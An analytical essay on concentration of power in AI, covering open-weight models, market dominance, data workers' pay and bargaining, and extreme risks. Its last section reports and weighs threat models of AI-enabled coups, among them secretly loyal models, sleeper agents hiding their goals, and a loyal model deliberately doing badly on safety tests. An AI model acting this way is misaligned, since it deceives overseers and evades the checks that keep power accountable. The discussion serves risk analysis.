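The best evidence against lasting concentration comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score on a broad index of capabilities. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grew daily after that. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

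These leads are short, but they aren't steadily shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in early 2025, was 130 days behind. Other ways of measuring give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The gap may be smaller on public questions because developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Raschka adds that companies may have had better unreleased models for some time.

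Even ten months is a short time for a company to recover billions of dollars. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's best models (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A closed developer can charge a high price only for what its model does better than a cheap alternative, and the alternatives keep improving. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with a combined score of 94.1 against 95.5. If this continues, models could become a commodity like wheat, which buyers choose mainly on price.

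Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, also helps followers. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained on the output of a closed one. Distillation can shorten a leader's advantage because it lets followers avoid much of the fixed cost *F*, but it only works if someone else has already paid that cost to train the original model.

Falling costs don't always help small companies compete. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of GPT-4's output by 92%. This was good for users, but a fall in the cost per unit, *c*, puts small companies at a greater relative disadvantage because the fixed cost, *F*, becomes a larger part of the total. A fall in *F* would help them, and the cost of matching last year's model does fall, but the cost of building the best model has kept rising.

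Critics reply that even a free model needs somebody's expensive computers. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, examine models, data, labour, software tools and compute separately. They grant that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on an open model. But they find that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, because the same companies still control most of the other ingredients. In a 2023 version of the paper, *Open (For Business)*, they complained that companies often use "open" as marketing.

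Later events partly support them. The best American open-weight model now comes from Amazon, which is also one of the largest companies renting out the computers needed to run it. Meta's licence for Llama excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the largest rival social networks couldn't use it freely. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising. Cheap models may increase the profits of chip makers and cloud companies, as cheap petrol helps to sell cars.

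But openness does take some power away from the developer. Moonshot can't raise the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro for people who have downloaded it, or take it away from them. If several cloud companies offer the same model, a customer who dislikes one can move to another without starting again. Widder and colleagues are right about compute, but an open model gives a hospital or a small business a choice it wouldn't otherwise have. That choice depends on companies continuing to release weights, which none of them has to do.

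### What would a financial bust do?

AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and many people expect a crash. It could hurt today's leading companies or remove their competitors. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI to the American railroads and warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt railroads into a few large systems.

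In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) prefers a comparison with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Investors lost fortunes when the boom ended, but the cables remained. Nandlall thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could buy data centres cheaply in an AI crash. They would face a much smaller *F* than the original owners did, and might rent computers to companies that can't afford them today.

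The better comparison depends on who has cash to buy in a crash. Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn large profits from older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside investors. After a crash, the cloud companies could therefore probably buy the model makers they already partly own. AI chips also become obsolete faster than rails or cables, so a newcomer who bought them cheaply would have only a few years to benefit.

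The cloud companies are financially vulnerable. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, notes that companies are paying for the boom with opaque debt from a shrinking group of lenders while their free cash flow declines. Schiff, a US senator, wants Congress to rule out a bailout in advance, and so does Sherer in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute. A bailout would probably leave the present owners in place, but refusing one wouldn't guarantee competition, because regulators who fear a collapse often welcome a takeover by a stronger company. In the 2008 crisis, for example, JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual.

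A bust would not break ASML's monopoly or China's hold on gallium. Nor would it delete the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Is market share political power?

The markets for lithography, advanced packaging and AI chips are monopolies or close to it, and a few companies dominate cloud computing and high-bandwidth memory. Model developers compete hard, but nearly all the leading ones are in two countries, and many depend on investors who are willing to wait for returns.

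These shares show how hard it would be to replace a supplier, but a supplier that is hard to replace doesn't necessarily have political power, which is the ability to make governments act or to stop them. A water company may have every customer in town while a public regulator sets its prices. ASML has no rivals in its most advanced machines, but it doesn't decide what anyone does with a chatbot. Conversely, ten companies with 10% each would score only 1,000 on the index, well below the American threshold, and could still lobby together against a law that would cost them all money.

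Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales on the connection between market power and political influence. Market power gives a company the money to seek influence and a reason to want it, since friendly laws protect its profits. In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman fears that the largest cloud companies could bring back the corrupt democracy of America's Gilded Age, when railroad owners bought politicians. The fear is reasonable, but supporting it requires evidence on lobbying, donations and government contracts, which market share indexes don't cover.

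Under Marciniak's more precise test, a company's power comes closest to private government when its service is important to people's lives and hard to replace, it makes decisions in secret, and those affected can't get an effective review. Market share is evidence only of how hard the company is to replace. Courts, inspectors and contracts can still limit a monopolist if its decisions can be seen and overturned.

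Korinek and Vipra think the link between market share and power would become much closer if AI could do any mental work that people can. The market for models could then be the entire economy, and they expect that concentration in that market would give the companies controlling it an "unprecedented accumulation of power" extending well beyond economics.

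## Whose labour does AI depend on?

Even the largest AI companies depend on many people they don't employ. When a chatbot explains how to appeal against a parking fine, most of the human work behind its answer happened months or years earlier, much of it in other countries.

### The work behind one answer

AI depends on the miners who dig up the copper for data centres' wiring and the factory workers who make and package the chips. *Toward AI Realism* (2024), an essay in the Marxist journal *Spectre*, adds ocean cable technicians, equipment installers and landfill workers. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) did most to make this physical side of AI widely known. Crawford visited a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, among other places. The book shows which kinds of work AI involves, but site visits can't establish how many people do each kind.

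The chatbot can explain parking fines because council officials, lawyers and annoyed motorists have written about them online. Developers copied that text automatically, usually without asking or paying the writers. A model trained only on such text continues whatever text it is given, so it might answer a question about fines with more questions about fines. Data workers therefore write good answers for it to imitate. Others read two draft answers and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

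Somebody also has to label violent and abusive text so that a filter can learn to block it. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, earned less than $2 an hour doing this for ChatGPT. OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered supervisors, benefits and infrastructure.

All these people depend on social reproduction too. *Toward AI Realism* counts "millions of paid and unpaid carers" among the makers of AI. By that reasoning, carers help make the products of every industry, so AI's dependence on data work distinguishes it from other industries, but its dependence on care doesn't.

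Nearly all data work belongs to the fixed cost of a model, *F*, rather than the cost of serving each user, *c*. The same ratings improve answers for a hundred million people, so the human time per answer is tiny. The total can also be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method it adapted for ChatGPT. This weakens the workers' bargaining position. If every annotator in the world went on strike, ChatGPT would keep running and only later models would be worse, whereas a strike by power-station workers could shut it down the same day.

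### What field studies of data work have found

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both of Microsoft Research, gave this workforce its best-known name. Gray and Suri studied people in India and the United States who did small online tasks on four platforms. These people had few legal protections, and a platform could close their accounts without explanation. Workers helped one another find good tasks and avoid bad clients, which the platforms hadn't planned for.

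The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project with participants in 13 countries, lets data workers choose the research questions. They have documented wage theft, sexual violence, trauma and isolation. This method can uncover abuses that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. But people with grievances are probably the most likely to take part, so it can't show how common the abuses are.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, a centre of the industry. The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Two-thirds of the workers saw graphic content at least sometimes, and 60 saw it every day.

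Wilson and colleagues found that people who saw more graphic material earned no more than the others, even after accounting for hours and experience. Economists expect unpleasant work to pay extra, because employers would otherwise struggle to fill the jobs. The most likely reason it didn't here is that the workers have few alternatives. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34.

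Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) designed the survey in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* with the African Content Moderators Union. Of the 58 people who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less. Fewer than half had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% said they worked more than eight. Low pay was the most common complaint, followed by emotional stress and fear of reprisal for speaking up.

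Both samples probably over-represent unhappy workers. Wilson and colleagues recruited through a workers' collective, and 67 of the 81 respondents in Pidoux and colleagues' survey were out of work. The surveys are good evidence that the problems extend beyond one employer, but they can't show what the average data worker experiences.

According to Pidoux and colleagues, the workers object to their conditions and not to the work itself, and the union isn't asking to abolish data work. Defenders of outsourcing have a strong argument against abolition. They can say that these jobs beat the alternatives, since people choose them, and that a boycott would leave Kenyans poorer. They can add that averages such as $540 usually cover formal jobs, while most Kenyans work informally. But the gap between $2 and $12.50 suggests, though it doesn't prove, that someone in the chain could have paid more.

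### Is data work women's work?

The evidence on gender is more mixed than some feminist writing implies. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 134 workers were men. The men did more of the content moderation and saw more graphic material, while the women worked shorter hours and earned less.

In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 Latin American annotators, more than two-thirds of them women, and found that many combined annotation with other jobs. Mushro argues that women carry a "triple burden" of unpaid care, poverty and unreliable online work. The paper opens with María, a mother of two in Caracas, who logs on at 4 a.m. because other people may have taken all the tasks by 4:15. She then checks for new ones while looking after her child and her own mother. The survey is too small to establish a pattern, and some of its percentages can't come from 30 answers,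 so fewer people must have answered those questions. Several of the women said they hadn't experienced discrimination, but a platform can treat men and women identically and still pay María less if caring for her family leaves her fewer hours to wait for tasks.

Feminists also argue that employers undervalue skills they associate with women. *Annotating with care for care*, published by the German political foundation FES, describes an annotator of road data in a rural Chinese county who now checks every street she walks down for traffic rules and roadworks. She worries that a mistake could send someone onto an impassable road. The article says that employers traditionally undervalue this kind of patience and attention. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) makes a similar complaint about India, where annotation is classed and paid as entry-level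 IT work. Researchers could test this claim by comparing pay for annotation with pay for equally careful work that men usually do.

### Some data work now pays very well

Some of the work of training AI is no longer done by badly paid clickworkers. Developers now want lawyers, doctors and engineers to write difficult examples and detailed criteria for marking a model's answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports the extreme case. The table shows how much pay varies.

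| Work | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling YouTube comments about gender, India | About $4.40 a day | *GENDIS* |
| The same project, Nigeria | About $8.60 a day | *GENDIS* |
| The same project, Kenya | About $10.50 to $13.90 a day | *GENDIS* |
| Mostly labelling and moderation, Kenya | Most often $200 to $300 a month | Wilson and colleagues |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |
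| Legal expertise | Up to $400 an hour | PYMNTS |

The lowest figures come from *GENDIS* (2026), an academic dataset that reports its annotators' wages so that readers can judge them. Most of the nine annotators had degrees. The American range comes from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count, and the highest rate from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A lawyer on that rate would earn a Kenyan annotator's monthly pay in 30 to 45 minutes. However, these are advertised rates, and nobody guarantees the hours.

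*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese translation of a report by *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, describes how Katya (a pseudonym) lost her work in content marketing to AI. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to the website of Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, but she found it suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she applied to Mercor after receiving a message inviting her to. An AI system interviewed her, and she had to accept monitoring software on her computer. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria for a client whose name nobody told her. Katya, who had been saving for the deposit on a flat, liked the work and the pay, but two days later the project stopped, and a few days after that a manager announced its cancellation.

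### Why is it hard for data workers to bargain?

Katya earned far more than a moderator in Nairobi, but she had almost as little influence over her employment. The structure of the industry makes workers easy to replace, so employers don't have to negotiate with them.

Developers seldom hire data workers themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how laboratories train their models, quotes Anthropic's statement that outside platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers there use global platforms, which treat them as independent providers. In the African industry, Pidoux and colleagues found 17 outsourcing firms and active operations in 43 countries. Some workers have contracts that call them customer service representatives, and two-thirds of respondents complained of strict confidentiality agreements.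 People who can't say whom they work for, and have never met the others doing the same job, will struggle to organise a strike, and if they do strike, the client can send the tasks to another country.

Workers have organised and gone to court. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes the early campaign by Kenyans who moderated content for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed dismissed moderators to sue Meta in Kenya, which Meta had resisted. In a newer case, 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, from Meta and Sama for alleged trauma and exploitation, and have not yet won damages (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Another Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective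 agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

Courts and unions can improve the terms of a job more easily than they can protect the job. A union at Sama can bargain with Sama, for example, but it can't make Meta keep its contract with the company. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. Sama said it had tried to keep the work and failed.

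### What does this add to a study of ownership?

Studying only ownership would miss much of this. Outsourcing firms compete for contracts partly on price, and their main expense is wages, so competition can push pay down even though the number of firms might make the industry look healthy by market share. Breaking up Google would not remove this pressure on wages.

The studies also show who bears the costs. A developer's accounts record what it paid an outsourcing firm, but not the treatment a moderator needs afterwards or the hours María spends waiting. If she spends four hours looking for a task that takes an hour and pays $5, her real wage is $1 an hour, though the platform can truthfully advertise $5. Klein and D'Ignazio call such costs "externalities", the economists' term for effects that a company's profits don't reflect. Workers also bear the risk of a cancelled project, and they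 have less money than the client to absorb the loss.

### Does AI replace labour or hide it?

Some feminists go beyond the claim that AI needs data workers. Hoang Minh argues that AI reorganises and obscures human labour rather than replacing it. In *The AI Fix?*, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) make a similar argument about what they call "algorithmic capital". They say that since the 2008 financial crisis, companies have increasingly profited by collecting data and building software that predicts behaviour. They credit Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* with explaining this, but complain that her theory covers capitalists and leaves out workers. They put labour, including housework, back at the centre.

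Their best example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When a family runs out of dish soap and Alexa orders more, a machine seems to have done a chore. But a warehouse worker packed the soap, a driver delivered it, and someone at home set up the device. Amazon also learned more about the family's habits. The example works well for housework, though ordering by telephone also hid the work done in warehouses.

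Martineau and Durand Folco expect smart devices to disappoint as labour-savers, as the appliances of the 1950s did. Betty Friedan observed that housework expanded to fill the time available, and the historical evidence partly supports her. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek found that American housewives without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, despite the arrival of washing machines. But in 2000 Suzanne Bianchi and colleagues showed that American women's housework almost halved between 1965 and 1995, while many more women took paid jobs. Machines can evidently save labour at home when people have a strong reason to spend their time elsewhere.

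The larger claim conflates the idea that people still have to make AI with the idea that AI leaves people with as much work as before. Suppose a chatbot replaces 1,000 copywriters, and its developer hires 50 of them to write examples. The chatbot depends on human labour and has also eliminated 950 jobs. Katya's story fits this example better than it fits either slogan, because she lost her job to AI and then got a worse one because of it.

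### Which work has shrunk, and which has grown?

Models now do much of the work that annotators did in 2022. They generate training text, and according to Wilson and colleagues, about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model follows written principles to compare the harmfulness of draft answers, which people had previously done. Programming needs even less human marking, because a computer can test code by running it. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mushro reports that simple annotation tasks are becoming scarce, although a single survey can't measure a decline. The redundancies at Sama are poor evidence of whether annotation is being automated, since a client can leave a supplier for other reasons.

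Expert work has grown because, according to the report about Katya, most jobs have no equivalent of running code to check whether it works. No program can decide whether a financial analysis is good, so developers have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what good means. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Much of this work may remain to be done. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task with at least five test questions in its collection of AI benchmarks, though Mercor sells such questions and so has an interest in finding a shortage. People also make recordings solely for AI to learn from. For the Ego4D dataset, 923 people filmed 3,670 hours of daily life from their own point of view.

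The feminists' best argument that AI will keep needing human labour is Gray and Suri's "paradox of automation's last mile". Whenever a machine can do a task, companies try to automate a harder one, and they need people for the part the machine can't yet do. This fits well with the history so far, in which annotators labelled photographs, then ranked chatbot answers, and now write marking schemes for lawyers' work. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, similarly argues that people still need to check synthetic data.

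The best reply is that a last mile needn't employ many people. Checking a sample of a million synthetic examples takes far less work than writing a million, and models can do some of the checking. If each of Mercor's 30,000 professionals worked 20 hours a week, they would fill about 15,000 full-time jobs. An industry ten times that size would employ roughly one American worker in a thousand, so it couldn't employ many of the people AI displaced. The pattern also doesn't have to continue. It has held because models couldn't judge the next kind of work, and their judgement is improving.

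The evidence supports a narrower claim than Hoang Minh's. AI still depends on human labour, much of which companies conceal, but it also replaces labour, and the remaining work is shifting towards experts. For workers whom developers no longer need, the concealment matters less than the fact that developers have no reason to bargain with them, which affects politics as well as pay.

Better data could settle much of the dispute. Developers and their contractors know how many hours of data work went into each model, at what pay and in which countries, but they rarely publish these figures. The feminists would be largely right about the making of AI if total hours kept rising as models took over more tasks, and wrong if hours fell while the models improved. Developers could also train two copies of a model, one with new human ratings and one without, and compare them. For housework, researchers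 could ask similar families with and without AI assistants to keep time diaries. For the wider economy, they would have to follow people like Katya for several years and record what work they find, how much it pays and who looks after their children.

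## When does concentrated power become a catastrophe?

Companies and rulers have little reason to bargain with people whose work they don't need. Researchers who study extreme risks from AI build much of their case on this point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that a dictator whose AI systems could do those supporters' jobs would no longer need them. In the extreme, nearly all power in the world could end up with one country, one company or one person.

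### Why rulers need other people

People who do a ruler's work can refuse to do it, do it badly or tell a journalist. A president who wants to jail opponents on false charges needs police officers to arrest them, prosecutors to charge them and judges to convict them. Most large undertakings depend on many people in this way. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Their leaders have had to convince these workers that the work was at least acceptable.

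An invented example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each participant in an unlawful plan independently refuses or exposes it with probability *p*. If the plan needs *N* people, the probability that nobody opposes it is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of opposing a plan, however many people the plan needs. A plan that needs 1,000 people then goes unopposed about 0.004% of the time. A plan that needs 100 people goes unopposed 37% of the time, and one that needs ten people 90% of the time.

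The 1% is only an illustration, and real people may be better at keeping secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used the same arithmetic to study how long conspiracies can last. He estimated leak rates from the American government's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and the scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. The rates ranged from about 4 in a million to 2.45 in 10,000 per person per year. He deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, such as counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as if they knew about PRISM, so the true rates are probably higher.

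At Grimes's highest leak rate, 1,000 people would have about an 80% chance of keeping a secret for a year but only an 11% chance of keeping it for ten years. Ten people would have a 98% chance of keeping it for ten years. A large group might therefore manage a quick plot, but a slow one needs few people. Grimes studied leaks, though, and a soldier who keeps the secret might still refuse to fire on a crowd.

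Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but in a coup they don't. Soldiers watch one another, and each is more likely to join if the others seem to be joining. Suppose the 1,000 participants always act together, and all of them refuse 1% of the time. Each person still refuses with probability 1%, but the plan now goes unopposed 99% of the time instead of 0.004%. Real armies fall somewhere between these extremes.

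A few refusals may not be enough to stop a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the coup in Chile in September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. The head of the navy, Raúl Montero, stayed loyal to Allende, but the plotters bypassed him.

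Copies of an AI model would probably act more uniformly than any army, because they share the same training. If a developer trains the model to refuse unlawful orders, a million copies will refuse if the training works, and perhaps none will if it fails. At least one developer, Anthropic, has tried to build in such a refusal. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This check is only as reliable as the training, and Anthropic could rewrite the document.

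### How could AI help a small group stage a coup?

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how one could happen. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. They identify three factors that would then make a coup more likely.

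One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which people could create without planning a coup. In one scenario, an army buys AI-controlled robots during an international crisis. The president, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president without making clear which comes first. The robots might later carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Clearer instructions would help, but in a constitutional crisis even judges may disagree about what the law requires.

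Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI system seems to serve an institution but works for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to arrange this. If AI systems had replaced a company's researchers, its chief executive could order those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to equipment the company sold to an army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected. Auditors' tools will improve too, but an auditor may have weaker AI than the company it inspects.

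The third is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Only a few companies build frontier models because they are so expensive, and access could narrow further inside those companies. Employees normally use a new model before the public does, but a company might restrict a model that can design weapons to a handful of people, while its chief executive demands unlimited use. If AI systems did the research, few employees would need access. The chief executive could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on safety tests so outsiders would underestimate it. With a big enough lead, a small group could hack an army's machines or secretly build machines of its own.

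These dangers reinforce one another. If AI systems that obey only the boss replace researchers, they could build secret loyalties into new systems without any human seeing it. Those systems could then give good advice to the person they serve and bad advice to everyone else. In one scenario, the head of an American government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser suggests making all future systems loyal to him, and the armed forces deploy them without knowing about this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project's head orders combat robots to surround the White House.

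AI could also help with older kinds of coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening, often by making success look inevitable. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell them all at the same time that the army supported the coup. The officers would then act together, as in the example where everybody does, because the plotters had arranged it.

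The scenarios are invented, so they aren't evidence of how likely such a coup is. They are useful because they show how ordinary decisions, such as buying robots in a hurry or letting an executive skip security checks, could remove the people who might later refuse to take part.

### Could power concentrate without a coup?

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, covers a wider range of outcomes. It concerns a future in which a few people make all the important decisions. The world is far from that now, since no country earns more than a quarter of global income and no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar describes three possible routes to that future: power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people can know. Power grabs include the coups above, but a coup in one country would not be enough, because no single government makes all the world's important decisions.

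The economic route starts with taxes. Governments have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals to become less accountable.

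A country or company might also outgrow everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another. If their economies double every eight years, the leader is about 9% richer. If they double every year, it is twice as rich, and if they double every three months, it is sixteen times as rich. But the other country catches up if growth slows again, and trade or copying can shorten the lead.

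People can't resist a concentration of power they don't understand. Companies and governments may keep their most advanced AI secret, events may move too fast for outsiders to follow, and AI assistants may give advice that favours their makers. Powerful people could also use AI to lobby each politician individually. Research capture is already a mild version of this problem. Hadshar says that interference with knowledge is the least studied of the three routes and probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration on its own.

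The routes are more dangerous in combination. Wealth buys political influence, political control brings more wealth, and both make it easier to mislead the public. In Hadshar's scenario, an American president tries to block a merger between two AI companies. Official economic models, which run on an AI system from one of those companies, predict that China will overtake the United States if the merger fails. Citizens ask their AI assistants, which also defend the merger, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. The companies' executives end up in control of most decisions without a coup. Gradual disempowerment differs from all three routes because people lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions, without anyone seizing that influence.

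### Four tests of catastrophe

Power is often concentrated without being catastrophic. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break each route to disaster into steps and ask why the safeguards at each step would fail. They argue that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it don't work. Their paper and the other accounts suggest four tests.

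The first is scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population. A coup in the United States would be terrible for Americans, but it would directly affect only about 4%. It would meet this standard only if its effects spread beyond the country. Forethought thinks they could, because rapid progress might let the country with the best AI dominate the others.

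Concentrated power also has to escape checks to become a catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a way for people to restrict what a government can do, since politicians who ignore voters lose office. Those in power can in turn restrict the people, for example by limiting free speech, and they may have better AI to do it with. Voting therefore stops being a check if the ruler can cancel or rig elections.

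It is harder to establish that concentrated power is permanent. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes from which humanity can recover from existential ones, which it can't, and they count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a long delay in recovery doesn't prove recovery is impossible. The Soviet Union, for example, lasted almost seventy years before it ended.

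So there must also be a reason why correction fails, and Hadshar offers three. Strikes achieve nothing if machines do all the work. A government run by AI could keep following a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. And a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to defeat it.

| Case | Scale | Checks on those in power | How long it lasted | What ended it, or why nothing would |
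|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's rule in Chile | One country | Very few | 17 years | Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990 |
| Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia | One country, where a quarter of the people died | None inside the country | Less than 4 years | Vietnam invaded |
| A worldwide monopoly on chip-making machines | Global | Courts, regulators and customers' governments | Not yet over | States can regulate the monopolist or pay for a competitor |
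| An imagined world government run by AI for a few people | Global | None | Indefinitely | No strikes, no rival states, and AI that outlives the rulers |

The Khmer Rouge regime was a catastrophe for Cambodians in any ordinary sense of the word, so a regime can fail one of these tests and still be intolerable. The tests are meant for judging the larger claim that AI could let a few people control humanity's future.

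Only the imagined world government passes all four, and that result depends on strong assumptions. Machines would have to do nearly everything before strikes became ineffective, since even a few hundred essential engineers could shut down a data centre. The AI would also have to keep faithfully serving a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Above all, the regime would have to defeat or outgrow states with nuclear weapons. Forethought and Hadshar make a stronger case for the loss of checks inside one country than for permanent rule over the world.

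Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference with a simple formula. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss once it has happened, then the probability of a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss is

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

If there were a 10% chance of a catastrophic seizure of power and a 90% chance of recovering from it, the chance of a permanent disaster by this route would be 1%. Nobody has reliable numbers for these probabilities, but the example shows that someone can consistently think a seizure of power is quite likely and permanent rule very unlikely.

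Concentrated power would still be dangerous if the rulers were kind. Hadshar concedes that AI might make everyone rich, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. But nothing would oblige them to stay kind, and people willing to seize power are unlikely to be the kindest. Even good rulers would leave everyone else without a say, and might impose their moral mistakes on later generations, as the Victorians would have done if nobody had been able to overrule them.

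### What do experts think?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

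| Question about power centralisation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47, the fourth highest of the 24 risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as now | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) |
| The same chance if they take practical, cost-effective precautions | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three biggest worries | 23.5%, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8% |

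The three risks ranked above it scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The fall from 18% to 11% suggests the experts think precautions would help, though they may have imagined different precautions.

The 18% covers far more than seizures of power such as an AI-enabled coup, because the category's full name was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide authoritarian regime that can't be dislodged. A bad enough financial shock would therefore count. In the published comments, one expert pointed to the share of the American stock market held by the ten largest companies, and another to large companies squeezing out startups. Political economists commonly raise both concerns about market power.

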